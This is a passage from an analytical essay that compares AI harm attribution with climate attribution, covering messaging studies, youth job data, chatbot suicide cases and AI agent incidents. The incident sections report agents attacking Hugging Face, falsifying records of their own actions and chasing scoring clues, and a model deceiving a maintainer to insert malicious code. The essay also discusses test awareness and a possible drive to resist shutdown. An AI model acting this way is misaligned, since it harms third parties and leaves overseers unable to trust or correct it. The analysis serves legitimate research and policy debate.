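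Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, raises a related objection in Transformer's late-2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* He expects that the better-informed members of a broad alliance "would be overwhelmed" by passionate people who understand the problem poorly, citing the dispute over data centres' water use. Climate campaigners had this problem too when Gore's film and the "connect the dots" protests linked warming to losses that scientists could not yet attribute to it.

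PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, has tried a compromise. Felix de Simone, an organiser at its American branch, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions. De Simone used to work on environmental policy, and he is determined to avoid the partisan divisions that developed over climate change.

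In late February 2026, PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group whose founders include Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. About 300 people came, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, far more than the few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, while others spoke about corporate power and the effects of AI on people's lives, and marchers often mentioned data centres and water. "We do not agree on everything," PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the marchers.

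Some advocates think AI's harms could support a single movement, as climate change's do. In 2023, the Second Thoughts blog post *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argued that nobody founds an organisation just to fight sea-level rise, because everyone knows it has the same cause as heatwaves. The post claimed that AI's harms also share a cause, rising capability. The comparison works only if they do, and so far few campaigners have acted as if that were the case. In June 2025, an article in Waging Nonviolence from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, described resistance to AI as "disparate and localized".

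Climate communicators have also advised AI risk advocates. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, argues that the climate movement relied too long on facts and fear, and that personal arguments about everyday life "were the way in all along". *Messages, frames and messengers* calls for an AI equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British organisation that tests messages and trains people to deliver them.

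The evidence from climate does not justify so much confidence. In their experiments, Thomas-Walters and colleagues found that messages about present damage hardly changed support for policy, but they did not compare these with messages about the future. AI advocates have started to run their own tests, some of which compare the two.

### Which AI messages work best

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six topics: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages, so a typical participant saw every message three or four times.

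Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which were the most consistent. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants. Such weapons would also cause a catastrophe, so existential risk may have done badly more because people find it hard to picture than because of its scale.

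This method measures which messages participants preferred rather than how persuasive each message was. Extinction could come last even if every participant found all 18 messages convincing but thought jobs slightly more urgent than extinction. The test also did not measure whether reading about jobs made people more or less worried about catastrophe.

Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. In a randomised trial published in March 2026, the group had 3,467 British adults read about various AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores appear to be relative to the strongest topic, so the text about extinction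 may still have had an effect. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Extinction was the weakest theme in both studies, but their results on jobs differ. Focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe may explain why. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but felt that it was up to them to retrain, so they could find a message about jobs compelling and still see no reason to sign anything. The issues that alarm people may also differ from those they find compelling or would act on. Transformer reports that, in Social Change Lab's research, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

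### From present harms to catastrophe

The closest thing to the missing reverse test comes from Engagious, an American research firm. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the results of two rounds of focus groups the firm held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The researchers expected that a speaker who began with current concerns would earn enough trust to introduce catastrophic risks.

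In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, more details emerged about how AI systems that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of that incident, which most participants had not heard about. The researchers report a "sizable persuasive effect", and many participants were horrified.

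These results suggest that talking about jobs and children does not alone make a catastrophe seem plausible, at least to conservatives. A real event that resembled the catastrophe did help. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation for *The Day After*, which was that viewers already had Hiroshima in mind.

The evidence is thin, however. Focus groups are small, and the summary gives no scores. The second script also differed in other ways, such as by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. Nobody heard the Hugging Face story without hearing about present harms first, so the groups cannot show whether starting with jobs and children helped. A better test would randomly assign people to hear about present harms, the Hugging Face story, both or neither, and then ask all of them about catastrophe.

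Some advocates have begun to argue from such incidents. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told sceptics of catastrophic risk that "the problem is now extremely clear", according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* from August 2026. Calvin's argument is closer to climate attribution than Sherman's, because Calvin treats an actual incident as an early case of the feared danger, while Sherman uses present harms to get people to listen. Calvin's argument is also open to dispute, since *Notes from the other existential risk* says that others soon described the break-in as a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off. The same piece predicts that attention will fade as it does after a flood.

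### What people say they fear

Many people say they worry about an AI catastrophe when pollsters ask. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls, including ones from 2023 and 2025, in which around 60% of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI.

The fear looks much rarer when people are asked other questions. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people were concerned about job losses and 27% about AI going rogue, the least common concern. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite surveys in which the public considered catastrophic risks from AI unlikely.

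Surveys of AI researchers show the same pattern. Hoes and Gilardi cite one in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. But in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% named out-of-control AI threatening human existence as their greatest worry. The most common answers were malicious use, at 11%, and jobs, at 7%. A researcher can be alarmed by a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about something that seems certain.

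Widespread concern about losing control of AI is therefore consistent with the message tests, since many people can fear a catastrophe while finding other AI problems more pressing. It is also unclear whether the fear has grown. Trippenbach and colleagues described it as steady in November 2025, but that was before the Hugging Face break-in. General opinion of AI has worsened slightly in Britain, where King's College London found that 52% of adults saw more risks than benefits in June 2026, up from 48% in October 2023.

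Campaigners may not need to convince people of the risk of catastrophe to win support for some AI laws. Participants in the first round of Engagious' focus groups supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Getting people to press for those laws is harder. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than unemployment, war, mental health and climate change.

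## Whether AI harms can be attributed as weather can

Advocates who talk about jobs, children or the Hugging Face break-in are claiming that AI caused a particular harm. Scientists can often check a similar claim about a heatwave, for four reasons. Weather station records go back a century or more. Warming from greenhouse gases is a single, measurable cause that affects every place at once. Climate models that reproduce the real climate reasonably well can also simulate one without emissions. And researchers define the event precisely before they estimate how much likelier it has become.

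No AI harm yet meets all four conditions. Harm from misbehaving AI agents comes closest, because researchers can change something and run the same system again. Economists who study jobs have good records but no otherwise identical economy without AI to compare them with. A court considering a death after conversations with a chatbot may have every message and still not know what the person would have done without the chatbot.

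### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. The study divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how far a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three rose by about 10%. The number in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

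The less exposed jobs stand in for the world without AI, which works only if both kinds of job would have grown equally without it. Experienced workers provide one check, since a slump in the software business, for example, should have hurt them too. But employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%. The gap for young workers also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology companies.

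The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. This weakens the comparison with experienced workers, because employers who become cautious for any reason tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts newcomers most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree, where more people start work before 22 and a general hiring freeze should affect exposed and unexposed jobs more equally.

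Education is a bigger problem. Young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this gap to 9 points. Allowing for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, with a standard error that implies a 95% interval from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 3. Graduates' jobs may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the written, teachable knowledge that colleges provide, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data cannot show which explanation is right.

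Exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, although by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier relative position. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they do not estimate a causal effect. In Fast Company South Africa's *How generative AI is reshaping prospects for Gen Z* (2025), Brynjolfsson pointed out that nobody had given AI to some companies and withheld it from others, so "we're just observing what happened".

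Even if the two groups of jobs matched perfectly, AI can affect the comparison group too, a difficulty that climate scientists don't have. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group has 100 young workers and AI removes 10 of the exposed jobs. Five of the people who lose out find work in unexposed jobs. Researchers would then see 90 workers in one group and 105 in the other, a gap of 14%, although AI removed only 10% of the exposed jobs and left only five people without work. Without AI, the 10 jobs would still exist and there would be no extra competition for the unexposed ones.

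Economists also lack a single measure of the cause comparable to global temperature. Exposure to AI is a judgement about tasks, and it does not show whether an employer uses AI. Use is also hard to define. Genre and Parpais, at the Banque de France, report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) nevertheless calls adoption by firms modest, and says that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because the record is too short. The payroll study covers less than four years since ChatGPT's release, whereas World Weather Attribution wants at least 50 years of data for weather.

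Researchers in other countries have made similar comparisons, with mixed results. The table's French results come from the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), and its Canadian results come from a Statistics Canada study reported the following month. The other results come from Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) and Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026).

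| Country | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in more and less exposed jobs | A 19% gap by June 2026 |
| France | Permanent hiring of young people in more and less exposed jobs | A larger fall in exposed jobs since late 2022, but no discernible fall in total headcount |
| Canada | Hiring in more and less exposed jobs | No broad evidence that AI cut hiring substantially; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |
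| Norway | Young workers in jobs with high and low exposure, before and after AI became widely accessible | No evidence that AI made young workers particularly vulnerable |
| Sweden | Job advertisements, and employment of younger and older workers | Fewer advertisements, mainly because of a weaker economy; young people find AI-related fields harder to enter |

The French and American results both show young people losing ground in exposed jobs while total employment holds up. In Canada the comparison group declined too, which points to a cause that affects all young job-seekers, such as a weak economy. That does not rule out some additional damage from AI, just as cool water in the Pacific did not rule out a role for warming in the drought of 1988. Norway is the hardest case to reconcile with blaming AI, because 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe,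 and an effect should have appeared there early. However, Norwegian workers may use AI without their employers cutting jobs.

A campaigner can fairly say that young Americans in jobs exposed to AI have fallen behind their peers and that it is a plausible reason. It would be wrong to say that AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs. The 19% is relative to what other young workers gained, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by only about 2%.

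### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. In Raine v. OpenAI, they allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, saying that he had thought about suicide for years before using it and that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times.

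Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether something can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it caused the harm in this case. It is beyond doubt that smoking can cause disease, and epidemiologists know how large the risk is, so Broadbent could use that figure to estimate the probability that smoking caused one patient's disease. There is no comparable risk ratio for harms from chatbots.

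News reports of deaths cannot show whether a chatbot raises the risk of suicide, because many people would have died anyway. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and that 12 in every 100,000 of them, or 12,000 people, would take their own lives in a year without it. If a tenth of those people mention their suicidal thoughts to the chatbot in the weeks before they die, 1,200 deaths a year will follow such a conversation even if the chatbot has no effect. That is enough for journalists to report a new case every day. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

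Comparing those people with other users would not help much either, since someone who is already suicidal is more likely to talk about suicide. A better study would use a change that users did not choose. Companies often release a new version of a chatbot to some users before others, so researchers could compare deaths in the two groups. But even two groups of a million users each would be too small to reliably detect a version that raised the risk by 10%. At the invented rate, each group would normally have about 120 suicides a year, so the new version would cause 12 extra deaths, and chance alone would often make the totals differ by 15.

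The total can also hide harm. If a chatbot talks 30 people out of suicide and pushes 20 others into it, there are ten fewer deaths, and the risk ratio is below one. The company could truthfully say its product saves lives on balance, even though the families of the 20 would be right that it led to their relatives' deaths.

The best evidence about a single death is therefore often the person's conversation with the chatbot. The Seoul judges who rejected the tobacco claim wanted to know about each patient's history and habits, and in a chatbot case the company may hold months of messages that record both. A court can read what the person said, what the chatbot answered and what the person did next, which resembles a storyline study of a single storm.

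An expert could even test whether a safer design would have answered differently by sending the same messages to a version of the chatbot with stricter rules. But this works for only one answer at a time, because after a different answer the person might have written something else, or closed the computer and talked to a parent. No experiment can show what Adam Raine would have done. California law makes causation somewhat easier for the family to prove, since conduct need only be a substantial factor in the harm, not its sole cause. However, conduct generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

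### Agents that attacked real targets

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs and using websites. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days on its premises. Two of them were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their recorded reasoning suggests they were mainly looking for clues about how the test would be scored.

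It is easy to establish who did it because these agents left messages and transcripts, whereas carbon dioxide from Chevron's oil looks the same as anyone else's. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

Explaining why they did it is much harder, because the test was unusual in several ways. The task designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and METR found that agents given an impossible task searched widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with hacking. METR did not test whether the filters would have prevented the attack but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the steps. OpenAI also ran tens of thousands of agents at the same time, some for days. An OpenAI researcher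 told METR that the company had trained agents to cooperate with each other in some situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests.

Removing any one of these conditions might have prevented the attack, so their shares of the blame can overlap, as those of dry soil and warming did in the 2010 Russian heatwave. The model's defenders can point to the impossible tasks and its critics to the model, and both can be right. The test conditions don't fully excuse the behaviour, because METR found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

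METR couldn't separate the causes by experiment. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so the investigators could not query it, and OpenAI's agreement with them did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. METR found only small, obvious trials of this, but could not rule out that it had missed others. Climate scientists have to correct for measurement errors, such as those from badly sited thermometers, but not for records falsified by the system they are studying.

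### Running the test again

Researchers did repeat a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in one of its hacking tests that July acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs with the company's Claude Mythos 5, the model did something the testers had not authorised. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project by deceiving its maintainer. AISI says the attempt did no harm.

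This test also had unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, and the model ran without its usual filters. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration mistake left the tasks with no apparent solution, and AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers also had not told the models not to manipulate people. They had not realised that this instruction would be necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend.

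Nine out of 43 is 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11 to 35%. The runs tell us more than one heatwave can, because each is another chance to see whether the event happens. But the rate applies to a hacking test with no solution and no filters, and is little evidence of how often the model would behave like this when someone uses it to write a report.

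Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built simulated copies of the original test. In both the incident and the copies, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. To test whether it had misunderstood the situation, the researchers changed what they told it. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation, unless the model did not believe what the researchers told it.

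Climate scientists have to simulate an Earth without human-caused warming, but an AI developer can rerun the same model with a single instruction, tool or filter changed. If the model attacks in 20 of 100 runs with the filters off and in 5 of 100 with them on, the risk ratio is 4. Unlike weather attribution, this doesn't require fitting a curve to rare values or assuming that the old climate resembled the new one. Researchers can also run the same test on different models. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

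The comparison is imperfect because the people and websites in a replay are still simulated, and a model may detect this. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's replay, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

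An invented example shows why the difference matters. An older model says it is being tested in 20 of 100 runs and attacks in 40 of the other 80. A newer one says so in 60 of 100 runs and attacks in 20 of the other 40. Both models attack in half the runs where they don't mention a test, and the newer one attacks half as often overall only because it mentions a test more often. The example assumes that a model behaves well when it suspects a test, but Mythos 5 often attacked after concluding that its victims were not real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it thinks it is in a simulation.

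Larger incidents are harder to repeat. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others within hours, so a second run with the same settings might go quite differently, much as the weather would. Testing whether a particular stage of training caused the behaviour would mean training the model again without that stage, which normally only the company that made it could do. METR has called for independent investigations to cover these root causes as well, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

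Rerunning an AI model cannot show how AI has affected jobs, because researchers can restart Mythos 5 repeatedly but cannot restart the American labour market from November 2022 without ChatGPT. Rerunning the software explains less about a harm the more that harm depends on how people and institutions respond to AI.

### What incident counts can show

Campaigners often cite the number of AI incidents as evidence that the danger is growing. The AI Incident Database collects cases mostly from news reports that people submit to it. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database in 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

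Such a count rises when AI does more harm, but also when more people use AI or when journalists take more interest in it. Suppose AI use triples, the harm from each use halves, and the share of cases that reach the news doubles. The database will record three times as many incidents even though AI has become safer to use. The gaps in Bikaner's temperature records produced a false trend in much the same way.

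Company disclosures have the same weakness, because a company that looked less carefully would have a better record. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic announced three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In August it came across transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The number of known incidents rose because Anthropic looked harder, not because its models had become worse. OpenAI revealed six more incidents when it introduced a new framework for disclosing misalignment (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents*, 2026).

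Unlike most databases, Anthropic's search has a denominator, the number of transcripts searched. Its four cases therefore give a rate, which another company could compare with its own if it searched the same way.

People also disagree about what to count. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that people have grouped incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI connected its agents on purpose. Someone studying whether models escape would count only the first, while someone studying careless testing would count them all. Definitions also affect counts within a single incident. METR estimated that at least 20% of the Hugging Face agents in its data showed a clear interest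 in tampering with their records, but an earlier estimate using looser criteria was about 50%.

Climate scientists had similar trouble defining events and dealt with it by publishing their definitions. AI researchers could do the same, and report incidents per million runs of a stated kind of task instead of the total number of incidents. They would still struggle to calculate such rates for harms outside the laboratory, because companies rarely publish how many people use a chatbot for a given purpose.

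### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. California has a much easier case on causation than Boulder or Multnomah County, Oregon, because it does not have to divide the blame among 180 producers, and the attack undoubtedly would not have happened without OpenAI's agents.

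Even if California proves that the agents carried out the attack, it must also prove that inadequate safeguards caused it. The court has to compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had taken adequate precautions, and the state must say what those are. The filters are an obvious candidate, since METR thinks they would probably have stopped much of the attack. OpenAI could answer that testers routinely turn them off, because a test with the filters on would not show what the model can do. Anthropic calls this standard for such tests, and AISI did it too. California might do better to argue that OpenAI should have isolated the agents properly or watched them more closely. Martin told Scientific American that the failure common to all the recent incidents was a lack of monitoring.

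An expert could then repeat the test with and without the missing precaution. If agents attacked an outside system in 30 of 100 repetitions without monitoring and in 3 of 100 with it, the fraction of attributable risk would be 90%, well above what a civil court normally requires. The repetitions would have to run in a simulated copy of the internet, so OpenAI could object that the agents had noticed the simulation. The repetitions would also be expensive if each one needed thousands of agents.

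Foreseeability depends on what OpenAI knew before the attack, so its own history is more relevant than most of the incidents that other organisations disclosed later in the summer. According to METR's report, agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and on 26 June one gained administrator access to an internal system. OpenAI paused some tests in early July while it dealt with that weakness, then approved a restart on 7 July. Agents began attacking Hugging Face within days. California can argue that the company had a clear warning, while OpenAI can argue that it responded and fixed the problem it knew about.

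The state will also need evidence of the damage. METR's investigators did not assess how far the agents had compromised Hugging Face, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published. A court has more power than the investigators had, because it can order OpenAI to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath. It could also ask for access to the main model, which OpenAI says it has encrypted and closed to its own researchers.

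## What present AI harms show about catastrophe, and which policies they support

California's suit is about who should be held responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Many people who cite the attack are more interested in it as evidence about future AI systems. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a future loss of control would have the same cause as the agents' behaviour that July.

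### The shared-cause test

Warming causes both the climate damage people have already suffered and the damage to come. It made the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest hotter, and more warming will make later heatwaves there hotter still. A policy that cuts emissions therefore addresses the present harms campaigners cite as well as the future harms they fear.

One can test an AI harm the same way, by asking whether removing its cause would also make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a company's hiring tool rejects qualified women because it learned from the past decisions of prejudiced managers. The company could fix the tool with better data, but that would not make a system capable of escaping human control any less dangerous. If researchers learned how to stop AI agents from attacking computers they have no permission to access, however, they would have solved part of the problem that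 worries people who fear a loss of control.

The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* argues for such a common cause. Developers reward AI systems for succeeding at tasks, so in this account a system may come to pursue success in general and seek capabilities that would help. The post calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" because agents trying to solve a hacking problem did things their developers had not intended. METR's finding that the agents were mainly looking for clues about scoring fits this account. The same tendency might lead a much more capable system to resist being switched off, since it can't succeed at anything while off.

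Even when a present harm and a possible catastrophe share a cause, the catastrophe would also require far more capable systems and the failure of every safeguard. OpenAI had given its agents some impossible tasks and turned off their filters, so someone can accept every fact about the attack and still doubt that it shows much about how agents behave in ordinary use.

Harm from chatbots is harder to classify. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* describes misaligned behaviour ranging from flattering the user to killing anyone who tries to stop the AI from fetching the coffee. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal teenager because its training had rewarded agreeable answers, the teenager's death and a loss of control over AI could both result from training that rewards something slightly different from what people want. But a company might prevent such deaths with parental controls,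 without changing the training.

Job losses only partly pass the test. They depend on rising capability, which the Second Thoughts post proposed as the common cause of AI's harms, and a catastrophe would require rising capability too. But a system that always obeyed its owner could put just as many people out of work as one that didn't, so job losses give campaigners evidence that AI is becoming more capable but almost none that people will lose control of it.

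### How much an incident should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on a probability. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, divided by how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the hypothesis that AI will cause a catastrophe starts with a probability of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. If an attack by agents on a real company was three times as likely to have happened by now under this hypothesis as under its negation, the attack raises the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. If biased hiring tools were only 1.1 times as likely to have appeared, they raise the original odds to 1.1 to 19, or about 5.5%.

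One can imagine a hundred equally likely futures, five of which end in catastrophe. If agents have attacked a real company by 2026 in 60% of those five and 20% of the other 95, then the attack has happened in 3 catastrophic futures and 19 others. Seeing the attack would therefore raise the estimated chance of catastrophe from 5% to 3 in 22, or about 14%. Biased hiring tools might appear in 88% of the catastrophic futures and 80% of the others. They do real damage to the people they reject, but seeing them would barely change the estimate because they would be common either way.

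These ratios are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. People also start with very different estimates of the risk. Transformer describes an informal 2021 survey of AI safety researchers in which some put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5% and others above 95%. A likelihood ratio of three moves someone at 1% to about 3%, and someone at 95% to about 98%. The two could agree entirely on how strong the attack is as evidence and remain about as far apart as before.

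Counting incidents can overstate the evidence. Three independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise a probability of 5% to 59%. But the best-known incidents of summer 2026 all happened in hacking tests, and Anthropic found its own only by searching old transcripts. After the first incident, the others should have been less surprising whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so each later one should have a ratio closer to one.

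### Whether contained incidents show that correction works

Some sceptics think the incidents should make people less worried. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that recent events support their expectation of gradual change. The public learned about the agents' behaviour while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm" and bad at hiding their traces, and reacted fiercely. Their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control.

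The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar prediction in 2023, saying that customers and regulators would put heavy pressure on companies to get rid of misaligned systems. One sign of such pressure is that OpenAI now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", according to a statement quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog.

Under Bayes' rule, an early incident can also lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. Suppose that a harmless early incident followed by a strong reaction occurs in 40% of the futures without a catastrophe but only 20% of those with one. If 5 of 100 possible futures are catastrophic, this sequence occurs in 38 safe futures and one catastrophic one, so observing it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 5% to about 2.6%.

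One reply is that the damage was small partly because of the target. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that companies had run such tests for years. He thinks models are now powerful enough for a failed test to spread into real systems.

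The sceptics Kapoor and Narayanan write that known control methods would have prevented the attack, but they also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. OpenAI tightened its requirements after its agents attacked another company. Learning from failure in this way works as long as each failure leaves people able to act on what they have learned.

The small scale of the incidents also probably does not favour either side much. Someone who expects a catastrophe would also expect minor failures first, because early agents are weak. A better test would be whether agents attack less often as they become more capable, in situations they do not recognise as tests. The UK AI Security Institute's results are mixed so far. Newer Claude models attacked less often but mentioned being tested more often, while GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI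 models.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

The assumption so far has been that a catastrophe would come from one powerful system or one act of misuse. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of abrupt disaster decisive and contrasts it with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

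Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined catastrophe in 2040 in which no single AI system has destruction as its goal. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have ruined public debate, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust official information refuse to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

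Under this hypothesis, the shared-cause test gives a different result for several present harms. Surveillance, fraud and job losses would be part of how the catastrophe happens, so reducing them would directly reduce the danger. People who document such harms and people who fear extinction would then have a reason to work together, which is one of Kasirzadeh's aims. But Kasirzadeh says that only some social risks have existential implications. A biased hiring tool would qualify only if, as well as treating applicants unfairly, it helped destabilise the economy or destroy trust in institutions.

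Kasirzadeh compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because carbon dioxide from every source is the same gas and scientists can measure the total in parts per million, while lost jobs and fabricated videos have no common unit. Societies can also sometimes repair one kind of damage while another grows. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and says researchers still need to model how the disruptions interact and check those models against historical data.

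Another objection is that earlier civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is true, but most of those economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is at least as good an example of resilience. The accumulative hypothesis gives campaigners a coherent reason to treat present harms as part of the larger danger, though it does not yet offer much evidence that the harms will accumulate.

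### Why a low probability may be enough

An advocate may not need present harms as evidence. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) defends the rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Its main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

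Price suggests comparing AI with commercial aviation, where roughly one flight in ten million has a serious accident. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, while a 5% chance amounts to 400 million.

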